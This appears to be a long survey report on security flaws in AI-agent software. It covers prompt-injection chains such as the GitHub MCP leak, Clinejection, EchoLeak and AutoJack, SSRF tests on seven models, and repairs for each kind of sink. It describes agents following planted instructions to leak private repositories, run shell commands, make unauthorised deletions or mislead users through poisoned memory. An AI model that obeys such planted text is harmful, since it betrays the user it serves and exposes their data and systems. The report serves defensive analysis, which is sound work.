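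TrendAI ZDI's *The March 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) describes the Excel bug as a simple XSS flaw that Copilot makes serious, and infers that an attacker could obtain only what the signed-in user can read. PC Perspective's *Leveraging Copilot In Excel To Steal Data Without Any User Interaction* (2026) suggests that an attack might start from a modified link in SharePoint or Teams, but notes that the published accounts do not explain how Copilot leaks the data. Mishcon de Reya's *Zero‑click excel bug weaponizes Copilot for data disclosure* (2026) suggests that Copilot processes a malicious file, for example through a preview pane, but Microsoft's advisory says the bug cannot be exploited through Excel's Preview Pane.

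The injected script may have given Copilot instructions as though it were the user, as in ShadowPrompt. It may instead have planted text that Copilot read as part of the spreadsheet, or used Copilot's network connection without involving the model. A model that recognised planted instructions would help in the second case, but probably not in the other two. Microsoft also does not say what the bug could do on a computer without Copilot, so its advisory suggests, but does not establish, that the bug combined with a weakness in the agent.

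Microsoft knew of no attacks when it published the fix, and considered them unlikely. GCVE's *Microsoft Excel Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded none either, and lists two conflicting severity scores.

### Whether the model could refuse anyway

A well-trained model refuses some requests even from its real user, so it might also refuse a harmful request from an attacker it mistakes for that user. LayerX accepts that ChatGPT might block some instructions in forged memories, but reports no case in which it did. Willison says recent models are better at refusing malicious instructions, though still "a very long way from being guaranteed safe".

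Refusal works best against requests that would be harmful whoever made them, such as one to write a computer virus. Attackers who can pose as the user can often rely on requests that real users also make, such as to create an account for a new colleague or to find a document and email it to someone. As Siu and colleagues observed about deleting a file, whether such an action is harmful depends on who asked for it and why, and these bugs mislead the model about who asked.

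If an attacker sends exactly what the real administrator might have written, and the model's other inputs are the same, the model cannot tell the two requests apart and will refuse both equally often. A model that always refused to create administrators would have stopped Costello's attack, but it would also have refused every real administrator who needed to create one. ServiceNow removed the agent, which was a more reliable way to get the same protection.

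Some forged requests look strange. Few people ask an assistant to send a token for their Google account to an unfamiliar website, so a more cautious model might have refused the request in Koi Security's demonstration. Koi Security shows the attack succeeding but does not say how often Claude refused. Its other examples, such as sending an email or reading a file, would be harder to distinguish from normal use.

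An altered system prompt makes refusal even harder, because the model relies on it to judge what is normal in the organisation. In one of CodeWall's examples, an attacker subtly changes Lilli's financial models. If the prompt tells Lilli to assume slightly higher growth in every forecast, the instruction looks like company policy, and neither the model nor the consultant reading the forecast has an obvious reason to object.

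The software that delivers a message can often check who sent it, which the model can't do. Claude's extension had access to the web address each prompt came from, and ServiceNow could have asked for proof of identity before linking anyone to an administrator's account.

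## Bugs that turn the agent's output into an attack

An attacker can influence what a model writes even when the surrounding software labels every message correctly. A model's output is therefore *untrusted output*, and a program should check it before acting on it, as it would check text from a stranger.

### Why developers trust what a model writes

Security researchers treat text from outsiders as tainted until code has checked it or made it harmless. If tainted text can reach a sink unchecked, the program has a taint-style vulnerability. Developers know to look for these vulnerabilities wherever users enter text, but they can easily overlook the model's output because it comes from a component they chose, usually arrives in the format they asked for, and looks harmless in ordinary tests.

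*Make Agent Defeat Agent*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, attributes such flaws to developers' over-reliance on model output. The paper also found that developers often wrote an instruction in the prompt where a check in code would have worked. For example, the prompt for TaskWeaver, an agent that Microsoft maintains, included an instruction to reject requests that posed a security risk.

Filtering the user's message for SQL doesn't solve the problem, because the message can be in plain English and the SQL first appears in the model's reply, after the filter has run. A database connection that was safe when only the developer's code wrote the queries becomes unsafe when a model writes them. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) describes models as a possible new source of untrusted input for existing sinks.

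### Eight old bugs that a model can reach

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, classify LLM-mediated web attacks by the familiar kind of bug each attack ultimately exploits. They argue that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to the bug rather than creating it. They cite documented examples for five of their eight classes and constructed the other three by analogy.

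| Old bug | What the model contributes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | A database query | Documented |
| XSS | Content for a web page | Documented |
| Template injection | Text that a page-building program evaluates as code | Documented |
| Command injection | A value that ends up in a shell command | Documented |
| Insecure direct object reference (IDOR) | The number of a record, which the server releases without checking who is asking | Documented |
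| CSRF | Later answers based on a memory that a forged request has altered | Constructed |
| XML external entity (XXE) | A document in the XML format that makes the program reading it open a file or address | Constructed |
| SSRF | An address for the server to fetch | Constructed, then tested |

The evidence for the documented classes varies in quality. For SQL injection, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian rely on an academic study of chatbots whose database accounts could read every table and run any kind of command. For IDOR, they rely on one blog post about a shop's chatbot, which looked up any order number and gave out other customers' email and postal addresses. The model answered a simple question and the server did not check whether the order belonged to the person asking, so a model that always recognised planted instructions would have given the same answer.

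The CSRF class fits the scheme poorly because the bug lets the attacker's text in before the model writes anything. The class also has more evidence than the label "constructed" suggests, since LayerX had already reported a forged write to ChatGPT's memory in 2025.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian leave out cases where software directly runs code a model wrote, because they don't count these as web bugs. Such cases make up 20 of the 41 flaws that Ma and colleagues found to need a model. Of the other 21, seven involve database queries, seven involve the agent's choice of tools or their inputs, four involve unsafe display, and three involve the way software reads the model's output.

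### The ticket-site experiment

To test the SSRF class, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a ticket site called TicketOracle. It holds concert details, prices and reviews, and an assistant answers visitors' questions about them. The assistant has one tool, which fetches a web address and returns the reply. The same machine runs an administrative service that can list and delete users. This service accepts requests only from that machine, so the assistant can reach it but outsiders can't. The bug, which the researchers included deliberately, is that no code checks which addresses the tool fetches.

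They tried five scenarios:

- **Port probing:** the attacker asks the assistant to contact a port on the machine and learns from the reply whether a service is running there.
- **Data leak:** the attacker gets the assistant to read out users' personal details.
- **Unauthorised change:** the attacker gets it to delete something, such as a user's account.
- **Blind change:** the same, except that the administrative service sends back an empty reply.
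- **Planted review:** the attacker hides instructions in a concert review, and the assistant reads them when another visitor asks about the concert.

In the first four scenarios, the attacker types directly to the assistant and supplies the internal address. The researchers ran each scenario ten times on each of seven models in April 2026. A trial succeeded if the assistant made the request and repeated the result to the user. The blind change gave the assistant nothing to repeat, so the researchers checked the server's log.

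They also built a second version of the site, whose system prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. The table shows how many attacks succeeded in ten trials.

| Model | Port probing | Data leak | Change | Blind change | Planted review | Planted review, with written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
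| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the written rules, about half of the direct attacks succeeded (143 of 280), but the success rate ranged from 100% on Llama to 0% on GPT-5.2 and Claude. Individual models were also inconsistent. GPT-oss never read out personal details, yet it made the unauthorised change in all ten trials. When the service returned an empty reply, GPT-oss and Gemini never made the change. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian don't explain this difference, which may be due to the wording of the requests.

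The written rules stopped every direct attack on all seven models, but had mixed results against the planted review. Successful attacks fell from five to none on GPT-oss and rose from six to ten on Llama. The researchers conclude that the rules amplified the attack on Llama, but they had also rewritten the planted review to get round the rules, so the new wording may have caused the increase.

The rules, including the allowlist, were also only text in the prompt, so only the model could apply them. This contradicts Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's claim that the allowlist catches forbidden addresses before the model can reason about them. If the fetching tool had checked addresses against the list, it would have refused the internal ones whichever model called it. The researchers recommend such a check but did not test one.

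The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. All ten trials of a scenario took place in one conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers. Claude's refusals shrank from long explanations to little more than a word, which suggests that it was repeating an earlier decision. Even if the trials had been independent, a model that obeyed a quarter of such requests would refuse ten in a row about 6% of the time. The researchers also did not adapt their attacks to each model, and they warn against treating newer models' refusals as a guarantee.

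Without the assistant, an outsider could not have reached the administrative service. A model that always recognised planted instructions would have stopped the malicious review attack, but it might still have carried out the other four attacks, because in those the attacker was the user.

### Three flaws in real products

One real command injection bug was in aws-mcp-server, an open-source program that lets agents run commands to manage Amazon's cloud services. It is an MCP server, meaning that it offers tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. NVD's *CVE-2025-5277 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that a malicious prompt could make the server run any command on its host computer. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-5277* (2025) gives severity scores of 9.4 and 9.6 under two versions of CVSS. GCVE (2025)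 lists versions before 1.3.0 as affected and credits the discovery to Raul Onitza-Klugman of the security company Snyk.

MCP servers often run on a developer's own computer, where an outsider can't send them anything. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian explain that a coding assistant can carry an outsider's attack to the server if it reads instructions planted in a project file. This attack needs both the bug and the model, so a model that always recognised planted instructions would prevent it. Anyone who found another way to reach the server could still exploit the bug. In April 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-5059* (2026) recorded another command injection bug in aws-mcp-server, this time in the code that handles its list of allowed commands. An attacker can exploit it without logging in.

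Azure MCP Server, which connects agents to Microsoft's cloud services, had an SSRF bug, CVE-2026-26118. STAR Labs' *Azure MCP Server* (2026) lists a CVSS score of 8.8 and an official fix for it. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-26118* explains that the server did not properly check the addresses it received. The server also sent its requests under its own identity, which typically has more rights than the attacker's.

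On the public evidence, the SSRF bug in Azure MCP Server Tools is an ordinary bug in agent software. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26118* refers to "an authorized attacker", and STAR Labs lists a low-level account as sufficient, with no action by a victim. Such an attacker could probably send the harmful request without any model. The bug could still combine with a model weakness if planted instructions made someone else's agent send the request. Blueinfy's *SSRF in Azure MCP Server Tools* (2026) presents the bug as a sign of the growing risks of agents, which is a broader claim than the official description makes. GCVE (2026) records no known exploitation.

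The flaw in LangChain, CVE-2025-68664, is harder to spot because the sink is LangChain's own storage format. LangChain saves messages and other objects as text and later rebuilds them, using a reserved label to mark its own objects. The code that saved data did not neutralise this label when it appeared in ordinary data. If an attacker got the label into a model's response, LangChain could later treat part of that response as one of its own objects and rebuild it.

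LangChain's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), identifies the model's response as the most common route of attack. An attacker could obtain secrets, such as the keys the application uses to call other services. Cyata (2025), the security company that found the bug, adds that an attacker could have the secrets sent to an outside server without seeing the model's replies. The company also suspected that an attacker could run code just by having the data loaded, but did not confirm this.

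Applications were at risk even if they loaded only data they had saved themselves, which developers would normally consider safe. Cyata's researcher writes that the bug "was the absence of code", and that it had gone unnoticed for two and a half years in a library with about 98 million downloads a month. Exploiting the flaw does not always require a model, because an attacker could also put the label in other data that users control. A model that resisted planted instructions would therefore have blocked the most common form of the attack, but not every form.

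LangChain fixed the bug in versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81, released in December 2025. These versions neutralise the label. By default, they also rebuild only objects on an allowlist and no longer load secrets.

### What automated searches found

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) presents LLMSmith, an early tool for finding remote code execution (RCE) flaws, which let an outsider run code on someone else's computer. LLMSmith reads a toolkit's source code and traces paths from a user's request to a function that executes code. The researchers used it to find 20 flaws in 11 toolkits, and 13 of the flaws received CVE numbers. They then tested 51 applications that looked vulnerable and successfully attacked 17.

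Reading code without running it produces many false alarms. AgentFuzz, which Liu and colleagues built for *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, also runs the agent. It finds the sinks in the agent's code, then uses a language model to write requests meant to lead the agent to each sink. It measures how close each one gets and revises the most promising. In tests on 20 popular open-source agents, it found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of them. On the same agents, LLMSmith found ten of those flaws and raised 332 false alarms.

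All 34 flaws were exploitable in practice, though 14 required the researchers to get round the model's instructions or refusals. They chose agents with a web service, which attackers can reach easily, and ran them all on GPT-4o. Other agents may have fewer flaws, and a different model might have blocked some of the attacks.

AgentFuzz examined 828 places where the agents' code used a sink. To see what it had missed, the researchers checked 83 of the places it had passed as safe:

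- In 78, an attacker could not control what reached the sink.
- In four, strict checks in the code kept harmful input out, for example by accepting only whole numbers.
- One was a real flaw, in which the agent stored harmful text from one message and used it in a later one.

If that sample is typical, the 20 agents contained roughly ten more flaws that AgentFuzz did not find. Later work covers more kinds of flaws. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) looks for flaws that involve several tools used in sequence. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* reports 36 flaws, in 16 of 20 popular agents, that let an attacker use up an agent's resources.

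### Repairing each sink

A repair has to stop the attack without breaking the feature. Ma and colleagues gave the flaws in their collection to five AI repair tools, each run with four models. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both. The right repair depends on what the sink does with the text.

**Web pages.** The application should neutralise code in the model's output in a way that suits where the text appears, because text that is harmless in a paragraph may be dangerous in a link.

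**Databases.** Parameterised queries are not enough if the model writes whole queries. The application should then use a read-only database account with access to only the tables the feature needs. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also recommend analysing each query's structure and rejecting destructive operations.

**Templates and saved objects.** The developer should write the template and insert the model's output only as a value. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1518* (2026) describes a separate LangChain bug that affected applications accepting whole templates from untrusted sources. When a program rebuilds saved objects, it should create only the types it expects, as LangChain now does by default.

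**Commands and code.** If an agent needs only a few commands, the application can avoid the shell and check each value it passes on. Some agents have to run code written by a model, so they can't simply reject all code. For coding agents that work without supervision, NVIDIA recommends an isolated virtual machine with limited network access, and human approval for sensitive actions. It reports that the safeguards in Cursor, a coding assistant, blocked a direct command injection attempt, but that Cursor then installed a malicious package whose code ran during installation. Liu and colleagues warn in their LLMSmith paper that strict isolation limits can stop some features from working.

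The server should search only the records that the signed-in user may see. The shop's chatbot could then look up any order number without finding another customer's records.

The program that reads an XML document should have external entities switched off, so that the document can't make it open other files or addresses.

The service that stores an assistant's memories needs the usual CSRF protection. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian suggest that it also record where each memory came from and ask the user to confirm important changes.

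**Web addresses.** The safest design doesn't let the model supply an address. On the ticket site, the model could give the name of a concert and the application could build the address. An agent that has to browse freely needs a fetching tool that blocks internal addresses, including those reached through a redirect. Network rules can block the same destinations in case the tool's check has a bug. The administrative service should also require a login, even for requests from its own machine.

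## Permissions and local trust that decide how far an agent reaches

On the ticket site, the administrative service accepted commands from the assistant because both ran on the same machine. This let the assistant delete users, though nobody had decided that it should be able to. The assistant had *ambient authority*, which is authority that a program holds only because of where it runs or whose account it runs under. For example, a program that a developer starts on a laptop can usually read all the developer's files, whether or not it needs them.

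*Least privilege* is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its work requires. An assistant that answers questions about invoices needs to read them but not to pay them. Least privilege limits what an attacker gains by deceiving a model, though it doesn't make the model harder to deceive. Ambient authority makes the principle difficult to apply because it appears on no list of permissions, so an owner can remove almost everything on an agent's list and still leave it able to reach a great deal.

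### Is an over-broad permission a bug?

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Its MCP server lets an agent read and change them through the user's account. On a public repository, anyone can open an issue, which is a post that reports a problem or asks for a change.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack in which the agent's permissions worked as configured. The researchers set up an account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories, then planted instructions in an issue on the public one. When the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, the model followed the planted instructions, read the private repositories and put what it found in a pull request (a proposed change) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The leaked details included the user's salary and a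 plan to move to South America.

Invariant Labs calls this a critical vulnerability in GitHub's MCP server, but also writes that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub can't fix the problem with a server patch. *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, from heise online, also reports that the demonstration used no bug in the server, and that the server gave the agent access to private information because it worked through the user's account.

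That leaves only the permission as a possible bug. In the forum thread *GitHub MCP exploited*, the commenter losvedir objected that GitHub already offers access tokens limited to a single repository. On this view, anyone who gives a model a token should assume that the model may do anything the token allows.

The objection works if the user only wanted help with the Pacman game. But many developers also want the agent to help with private projects, and they usually set its permissions before they know what they will ask it to do. They need to give it access to both public and private repositories, though rarely for the same task.

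As with the email assistant that could delete backups, the permission is a bug if none of the agent's tasks require it. The same token is therefore a misconfiguration for a developer who uses the agent only on public code, but a reasonable choice for one who uses it on everything. A leak would combine a bug with a model weakness in the first case, but would result from prompt injection without a bug in the second.

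In both cases, the permission would be harmless without the agent, since it only covers what the account's owner can already do. A model that always recognised planted instructions would also have prevented both leaks. Invariant Labs argues that training models is not enough, because the demonstrated attack worked on Claude 4 Opus, a recent and well-aligned model. One successful attack shows that the model could fail, but not how often. Invariant Labs also sells the kind of external control it recommends.

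One of its recommendations is to limit an agent to one repository per session. Other design rules of this kind also restrict which powers an agent can combine. The rule would have stopped the leak even after the model had followed the planted instructions. It would also stop the agent from copying a fix from one project to another, which some users will want to do.

Users could also have stopped the leak. By default, Claude Desktop, the application in the demonstration, asks for confirmation before each tool call, and these requests reach the real user, unlike those in the ServiceNow attack. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that checking each action would avoid the problem, but that the researchers suspect many users choose to allow every call.

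GitHub (2025) later added a partial fix that scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access credentials. It should catch a leaked password, but the salary in the demonstration would probably get through because it doesn't look like a credential.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that agents on Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine had overly broad permissions by default. An attacker who compromised one agent could use them to reach far beyond it. *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (OECD, 2026) reports that the exposed material included sensitive customer data and some of Google's own code, and that Google responded with new documentation and guidance. A customer's chatbot has no need to read Google's code, so these permissions were broader than necessary. A safer default would also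 protect customers who don't read the guidance or change their settings.

### A hostile page on a trusted machine

Developers often run services without a login on their own computers because they assume only they can connect. A website open in the developer's browser might also try to connect, so a well-designed service checks the origin of each request and rejects those from outside sites. Microsoft's AutoJack research, published in June 2026, examines how an agent browsing the web on the same machine affects this setup.

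The flaw was in AutoGen Studio, an interface for building and testing agents with AutoGen, a toolkit from Microsoft Research. One of its local services started MCP servers on request. Microsoft found three weaknesses in it:

- The service trusted any connection whose origin was the local machine.
- AutoGen Studio's login check skipped the service, because the design left the service to do its own check, and it never did. Switching on logins in the settings therefore made no difference.
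- The service started whatever program the request named, with no allowlist.

In Microsoft's demonstration, a developer asked an agent to summarise a web page. The agent's browser loaded the page, a script in it contacted the local service, and AutoGen Studio opened the calculator on the developer's desktop. An attacker could have run a more harmful program with the developer's permissions. Microsoft reported no attacks outside its own research.

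The model made no mistake in this demonstration. The developer had asked about that page, and the agent had to open it to write a summary. The script then ran in the browser without further output from the model, so there was no planted instruction for the model to detect or reject.

An attacker could also plant text elsewhere that persuades the agent to open the hostile page. A model that always recognised planted instructions would ignore that text, but it would still open any hostile page that its user asked about. Microsoft acknowledges that Prompt Shields, its detector of planted instructions, may catch the text that sends an agent to the page but does not intercept the page's script.

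Microsoft says the attack would have failed without the agent. If the developer had opened the page in an ordinary browser, the browser would have reported the outside site as the origin and the service would have refused the connection. The Hacker News (2026) gives the same explanation and adds that anything an agent loads on the machine inherits the machine's local identity.

This explanation is incomplete. A page's origin normally depends on the address it came from, not on the computer displaying it, so the agent's browser should have reported the outside site too. Microsoft writes that the origin is "whatever the agent navigated to" and also that it passes the check, but doesn't explain how both can be true. It describes the demonstration as a controlled local test, so the hostile page may have come from the local machine. If so, the demonstration doesn't show that a page on an ordinary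 outside website could have done the same.

The broader warning still applies, because origin checks rely on a browser to report the origin accurately, and many agents have tools that open connections without a browser. A service that can start programs needs to verify who is connecting, which a login can do, rather than trust a connection because it is local.

Other local services are exposed even without a browsing agent. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package* describes a service used by the coding assistant Cline that didn't check the origin of connections at all. Any website the developer visited in an ordinary browser could connect to it, read the messages of the developer's agents and send them prompts, which could let the attacker run code on the computer.

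Microsoft and The Hacker News disagree about who was at risk from AutoJack. Microsoft says the affected service was never in a release on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public catalogue of installable Python software. It checked the current stable release, version 0.4.2.2, and did not find the service. The Hacker News downloaded two pre-release builds from PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and found the vulnerable code in both. pepy.tech's *autogenstudio*, a page of download statistics, gives the second build's release date as 23 July 2025.

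Microsoft's statement is therefore true of the stable release but false of PyPI as a whole. The practical difference is small, because the standard installation command ignores pre-releases unless the user asks for one. Developers who asked for one were exposed, as were those who built AutoGen Studio from its public source code before the fix. The download statistics don't count either pre-release separately, so the number of people affected is unknown.

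The developers fixed the source code in March 2026. The service now looks up settings stored on the server instead of taking a program name from the connection request. It also rejects sessions it doesn't recognise, and the normal login check now covers it. In June, The Hacker News reported that no version on PyPI yet included the fix and that the two vulnerable builds were still available. Microsoft also recommends running browsing agents under a different account from the developer's, or in a separate container or virtual machine, so that a hostile page doesn't get the developer's permissions.

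### An agent that sorted issues beside the release process

Cline's developers made a different mistake by letting an agent with few formal permissions reach the credentials for publishing their software. Cline is open source and has more than five million installs. On 21 December 2025 they added an agent, based on Claude, to read and respond to new GitHub issues. In February 2026, *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan, showed that anyone with a GitHub account could have used this agent to take over Cline's releases.

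Four misplaced kinds of trust made this possible:

1. Any GitHub user could set the agent to work by opening an issue, and the issue's title went directly into the model's prompt.
2. The agent could run shell commands, which sorting issues does not require.
3. The agent's automated job shared a build cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test version. A build cache keeps files from earlier jobs so that later ones run faster.
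4. The nightly job's credentials could also publish Cline's main releases.

An attacker who planted instructions in a title could therefore run code in the agent's job and alter files in the cache. The nightly job would later load those files and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing credentials.

Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that the agent's job could read the repository and write on issues, but could not change the code. Willison (2026), in *Clinejection*, points out that it also had no access to the publishing credentials, which would have limited the damage if its cache had been separate from the one used for releases. Regardless of these permissions, GitHub gave cache access to every job that ran on the repository's default branch, the main line of its code. Cline's maintainers had partly applied least privilege, but this ambient authority still connected the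 agent to the release process.

Khan tested the first step on a copy of Cline's repository. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the planted instruction in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many there were. A model that always recognised planted instructions would have stopped the attack at this step.

Without the agent, an outsider could not have run code by opening an issue. Khan notes that attackers previously had to contribute code, compromise a maintainer or exploit a badly configured build job to get into such a system. The other faults would have remained, and an attacker who got in by one of those routes could still have used the cache to reach the credentials.

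Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) argues that neither conventional advice nor AI-specific defences cover the whole attack. A scanner for planted instructions doesn't check for altered cache files, and a guide to securing build systems may not mention that an issue's title could act as a command. This fairly explains how the faults went unnoticed, but either kind of defence could still have stopped the attack. Removing the shell tool would have been enough, and so would keeping the release job away from the cache.

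Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline, but got no substantive reply. He published it on 9 February. Within 30 minutes Cline removed the agent and began replacing its credentials. It also stopped the release jobs from using the cache.

One replacement failed because Cline's staff deleted the wrong token when they meant to revoke the one for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. They then checked an npm page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one. On 10 February Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working credentials. He passed the warning on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked all the old tokens.

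On 17 February, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the only change was an added script that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source AI agent. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated the unauthorised one seven minutes later. It also revoked the correct token.

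The unauthorised version was therefore current for about eight hours. In that time, developers and automated systems downloaded it roughly 4,000 times, according to a count by the security company StepSecurity, reported in The Hacker News (2026). This figure counts downloads, though some accounts may give it as a number of installs. A download doesn't always lead to an installation, and one person can download a package repeatedly.

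The advisory rates the incident as low severity. OpenClaw is not malicious, and Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News that the added script didn't start OpenClaw's background service. Snyk, which has a partnership with Cline, emphasises that the incident could have been much worse, because an attacker with the credentials for Cline's editor extension could have sent harmful code to every developer with automatic updates switched on. Cline's audit found no unauthorised release of the extension.

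Cline has since moved npm publishing to a system that verifies each release through GitHub, so it no longer needs a permanent token that someone could steal. Khan recommends limiting any future issue-sorting agent to reading files and running a few necessary GitHub commands. He also advises publishing nightly versions under a separate name and account, so that their credentials can't release the main product.

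### How the attacker got Cline's token

The evidence suggests but doesn't prove that the unknown attacker exploited the flaw Khan had described, though Snyk states this as fact. Khan found that several of Cline's nightly jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February, before the flaw was public, in a way characteristic of a cache-altering tool he had written and released. He calls the issue-sorting agent "the most obvious path" into the cache but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it.

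The traces could suggest that Khan's own testing caused the failures. But in a later note reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, he says he tested the attack only on a copy and ran no overt tests on Cline's repository.

*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an outside investigation, attributes the attack "with HIGH confidence" to an unknown person who found Khan's public test repository while Khan was still trying to reach Cline. This would explain how the attacker knew of the flaw before Khan published it. Khan writes only that whoever published the package was "presumably" the person who had exploited the same flaw. The outside investigation used Raptor, an AI-assisted forensic tool, according to a companion article, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise*.

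If the attacker got the token through the agent, the incident is a rare case of an attacker combining ordinary bugs with a model weakness against a real product. If the attacker got it another way, it was ordinary credential theft, and Khan's work remains a demonstration of what the agent made possible. Either way, the release on 17 February also depended on Cline's failure to revoke the token, which had nothing to do with a model.

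### One edit permission on Google's chatbot platform

Least privilege also fails if a permission allows more than its name suggests. Companies use Google's Dialogflow CX to build customer service chatbots. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (July 2026) described how someone with permission to edit one of these chatbots could have taken over others in the same Google Cloud project, which is how customers group their services.

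The permission covered playbooks, which set out how a chatbot should handle a conversation. A playbook could include a developer's own Python code, so anyone with permission to edit one could also run code. Within a project, all the chatbots that used this feature ran their code in one shared environment, where code from one chatbot could replace the program that ran the code of all the others.

An attacker could then have read conversations as they happened and made the chatbots send any message. The Hacker News (2026) gives the example of asking users to re-enter their passwords. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) notes that companies use the platform for financial services and health care as well as customer support, so the conversations could be sensitive. These companies could not inspect the shared environment, which belonged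 to Google. Their logs did not record the replacement, and an attacker could have restored the original playbook afterwards.

The Hacker News points out that the attack required an existing edit permission, which limits the likely attackers to malicious insiders and people who have taken over a developer's account. It also affected only organisations that used custom code in their playbooks.

Rogue Agent was an ordinary bug in agent software, like the flaws in Paperclip. The model played no part in the takeover, because the attacker's code ran outside it and could send customers messages that the model had never written. A model that always recognised planted instructions would not have prevented the takeover, and the same lack of separation would have been dangerous on a platform for chatbots with fixed scripts. Chatbots do collect valuable conversations, which partly supports Varonis's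 view that the flaw shows AI gives attackers more to attack.

A company that let a contractor edit one chatbot and nothing else would have followed the principle of least privilege, but only Google could enforce the boundary between that chatbot and the rest. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google released a first fix in April 2026 and completed the repair in June. Varonis knows of no attacks before the repair, but both companies advise customers to check their records for suspicious playbook edits.

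## Bugs that let data out once the agent has read it

An agent's permissions determine what data it can read, but an attacker who wants to steal that data also needs a way to get it out. Suppose an attacker plants instructions in an email that make an AI office assistant search the user's inbox for passwords. If the assistant can show what it finds only to the user, who can already read the inbox, the attacker gets nothing.

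### Why exits are hard to list

Some of the ways an agent can leak data are easy to spot, such as an email tool or the public pull request in the attack on GitHub's MCP server. Others are part of how a chat window displays text. If an assistant's reply includes an image with private data in its address, the data can leak as soon as the image loads. A link can leak the same data, but only if the user clicks it. Willison (2025) describes the ways a tool could pass stolen data to an attacker as "almost limitless" in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*.

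A content security policy limits the browser to approved domains, but some of these run services that fetch outside addresses on request, for example to preview a link or find similar pictures. If the outside address contains stolen data, the service sends that data to the outside server when it fetches the address. Security researchers call such a service a trusted proxy. An approved domain can also change hands. And if the assistant's own servers fetch web pages, the browser's policy doesn't apply to those requests.

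Finding the ways data can leave therefore means checking what each approved domain does with the requests it receives, which can be a lot of work. Microsoft 365 Copilot is the version of Microsoft's assistant that searches a company's emails, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) prints the list of places from which Copilot's page could load images. It had 29 different entries, 11 of which allowed every subdomain of a domain.

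### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 Willison named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. He calls the combination the "lethal trifecta" and argues that the only reliable way to prevent this kind of theft is to remove one of the three. That September, Willison (2025) wrote that outside communication is generally the easiest to remove. Most companies have fixed such flaws by blocking it.

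An agent with only two of the three capabilities can still do harm. A diverted agent that has no exit, for example, can mislead its own user. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a web page that wrote an attacker's instructions into Copilot's memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. In one demonstration, the researchers used the memory to make Copilot tell the user that a known software flaw posed no risk. The altered memory also lasts into later conversations, when the agent may have an exit it lacked before.

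An agent can do damage even without private data. Cline's issue-sorting agent worked on public code and had no direct access to the release credentials, but an attacker who redirected it could have altered files that the release job used later.

Ruling out an agent's exposure to untrusted content is harder. Willison's definition covers any way for an attacker's text to reach the model, so it includes forged messages like those in the ServiceNow case. A developer who thinks only of emails and web pages may overlook a bug that lets strangers write to the agent as its user, and wrongly conclude that the agent is safe. Even without an attacker, an agent that holds private data and can send email may send a file to the wrong person.

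The trifecta is therefore a good test for data theft, which is how Willison presents it, but not for harm in general.

### Two attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) and SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) are attack chains against Microsoft 365 Copilot. Aim Labs, which later became Cato AI Labs, found EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and it became public on 11 June 2025. The security company Varonis published SearchLeak on 15 June 2026. Both chains made Copilot find private data and put it in the address of an image, but they carried out each step differently.

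EchoLeak began with an email that any outsider could send. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the mailbox for relevant messages and adds them to the model's input. The attacker's email covered several common workplace topics to make Copilot more likely to retrieve it. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but did have to use Copilot. Microsoft's classifier for detecting planted instructions missed the ones in this email because they read like instructions to an employee.

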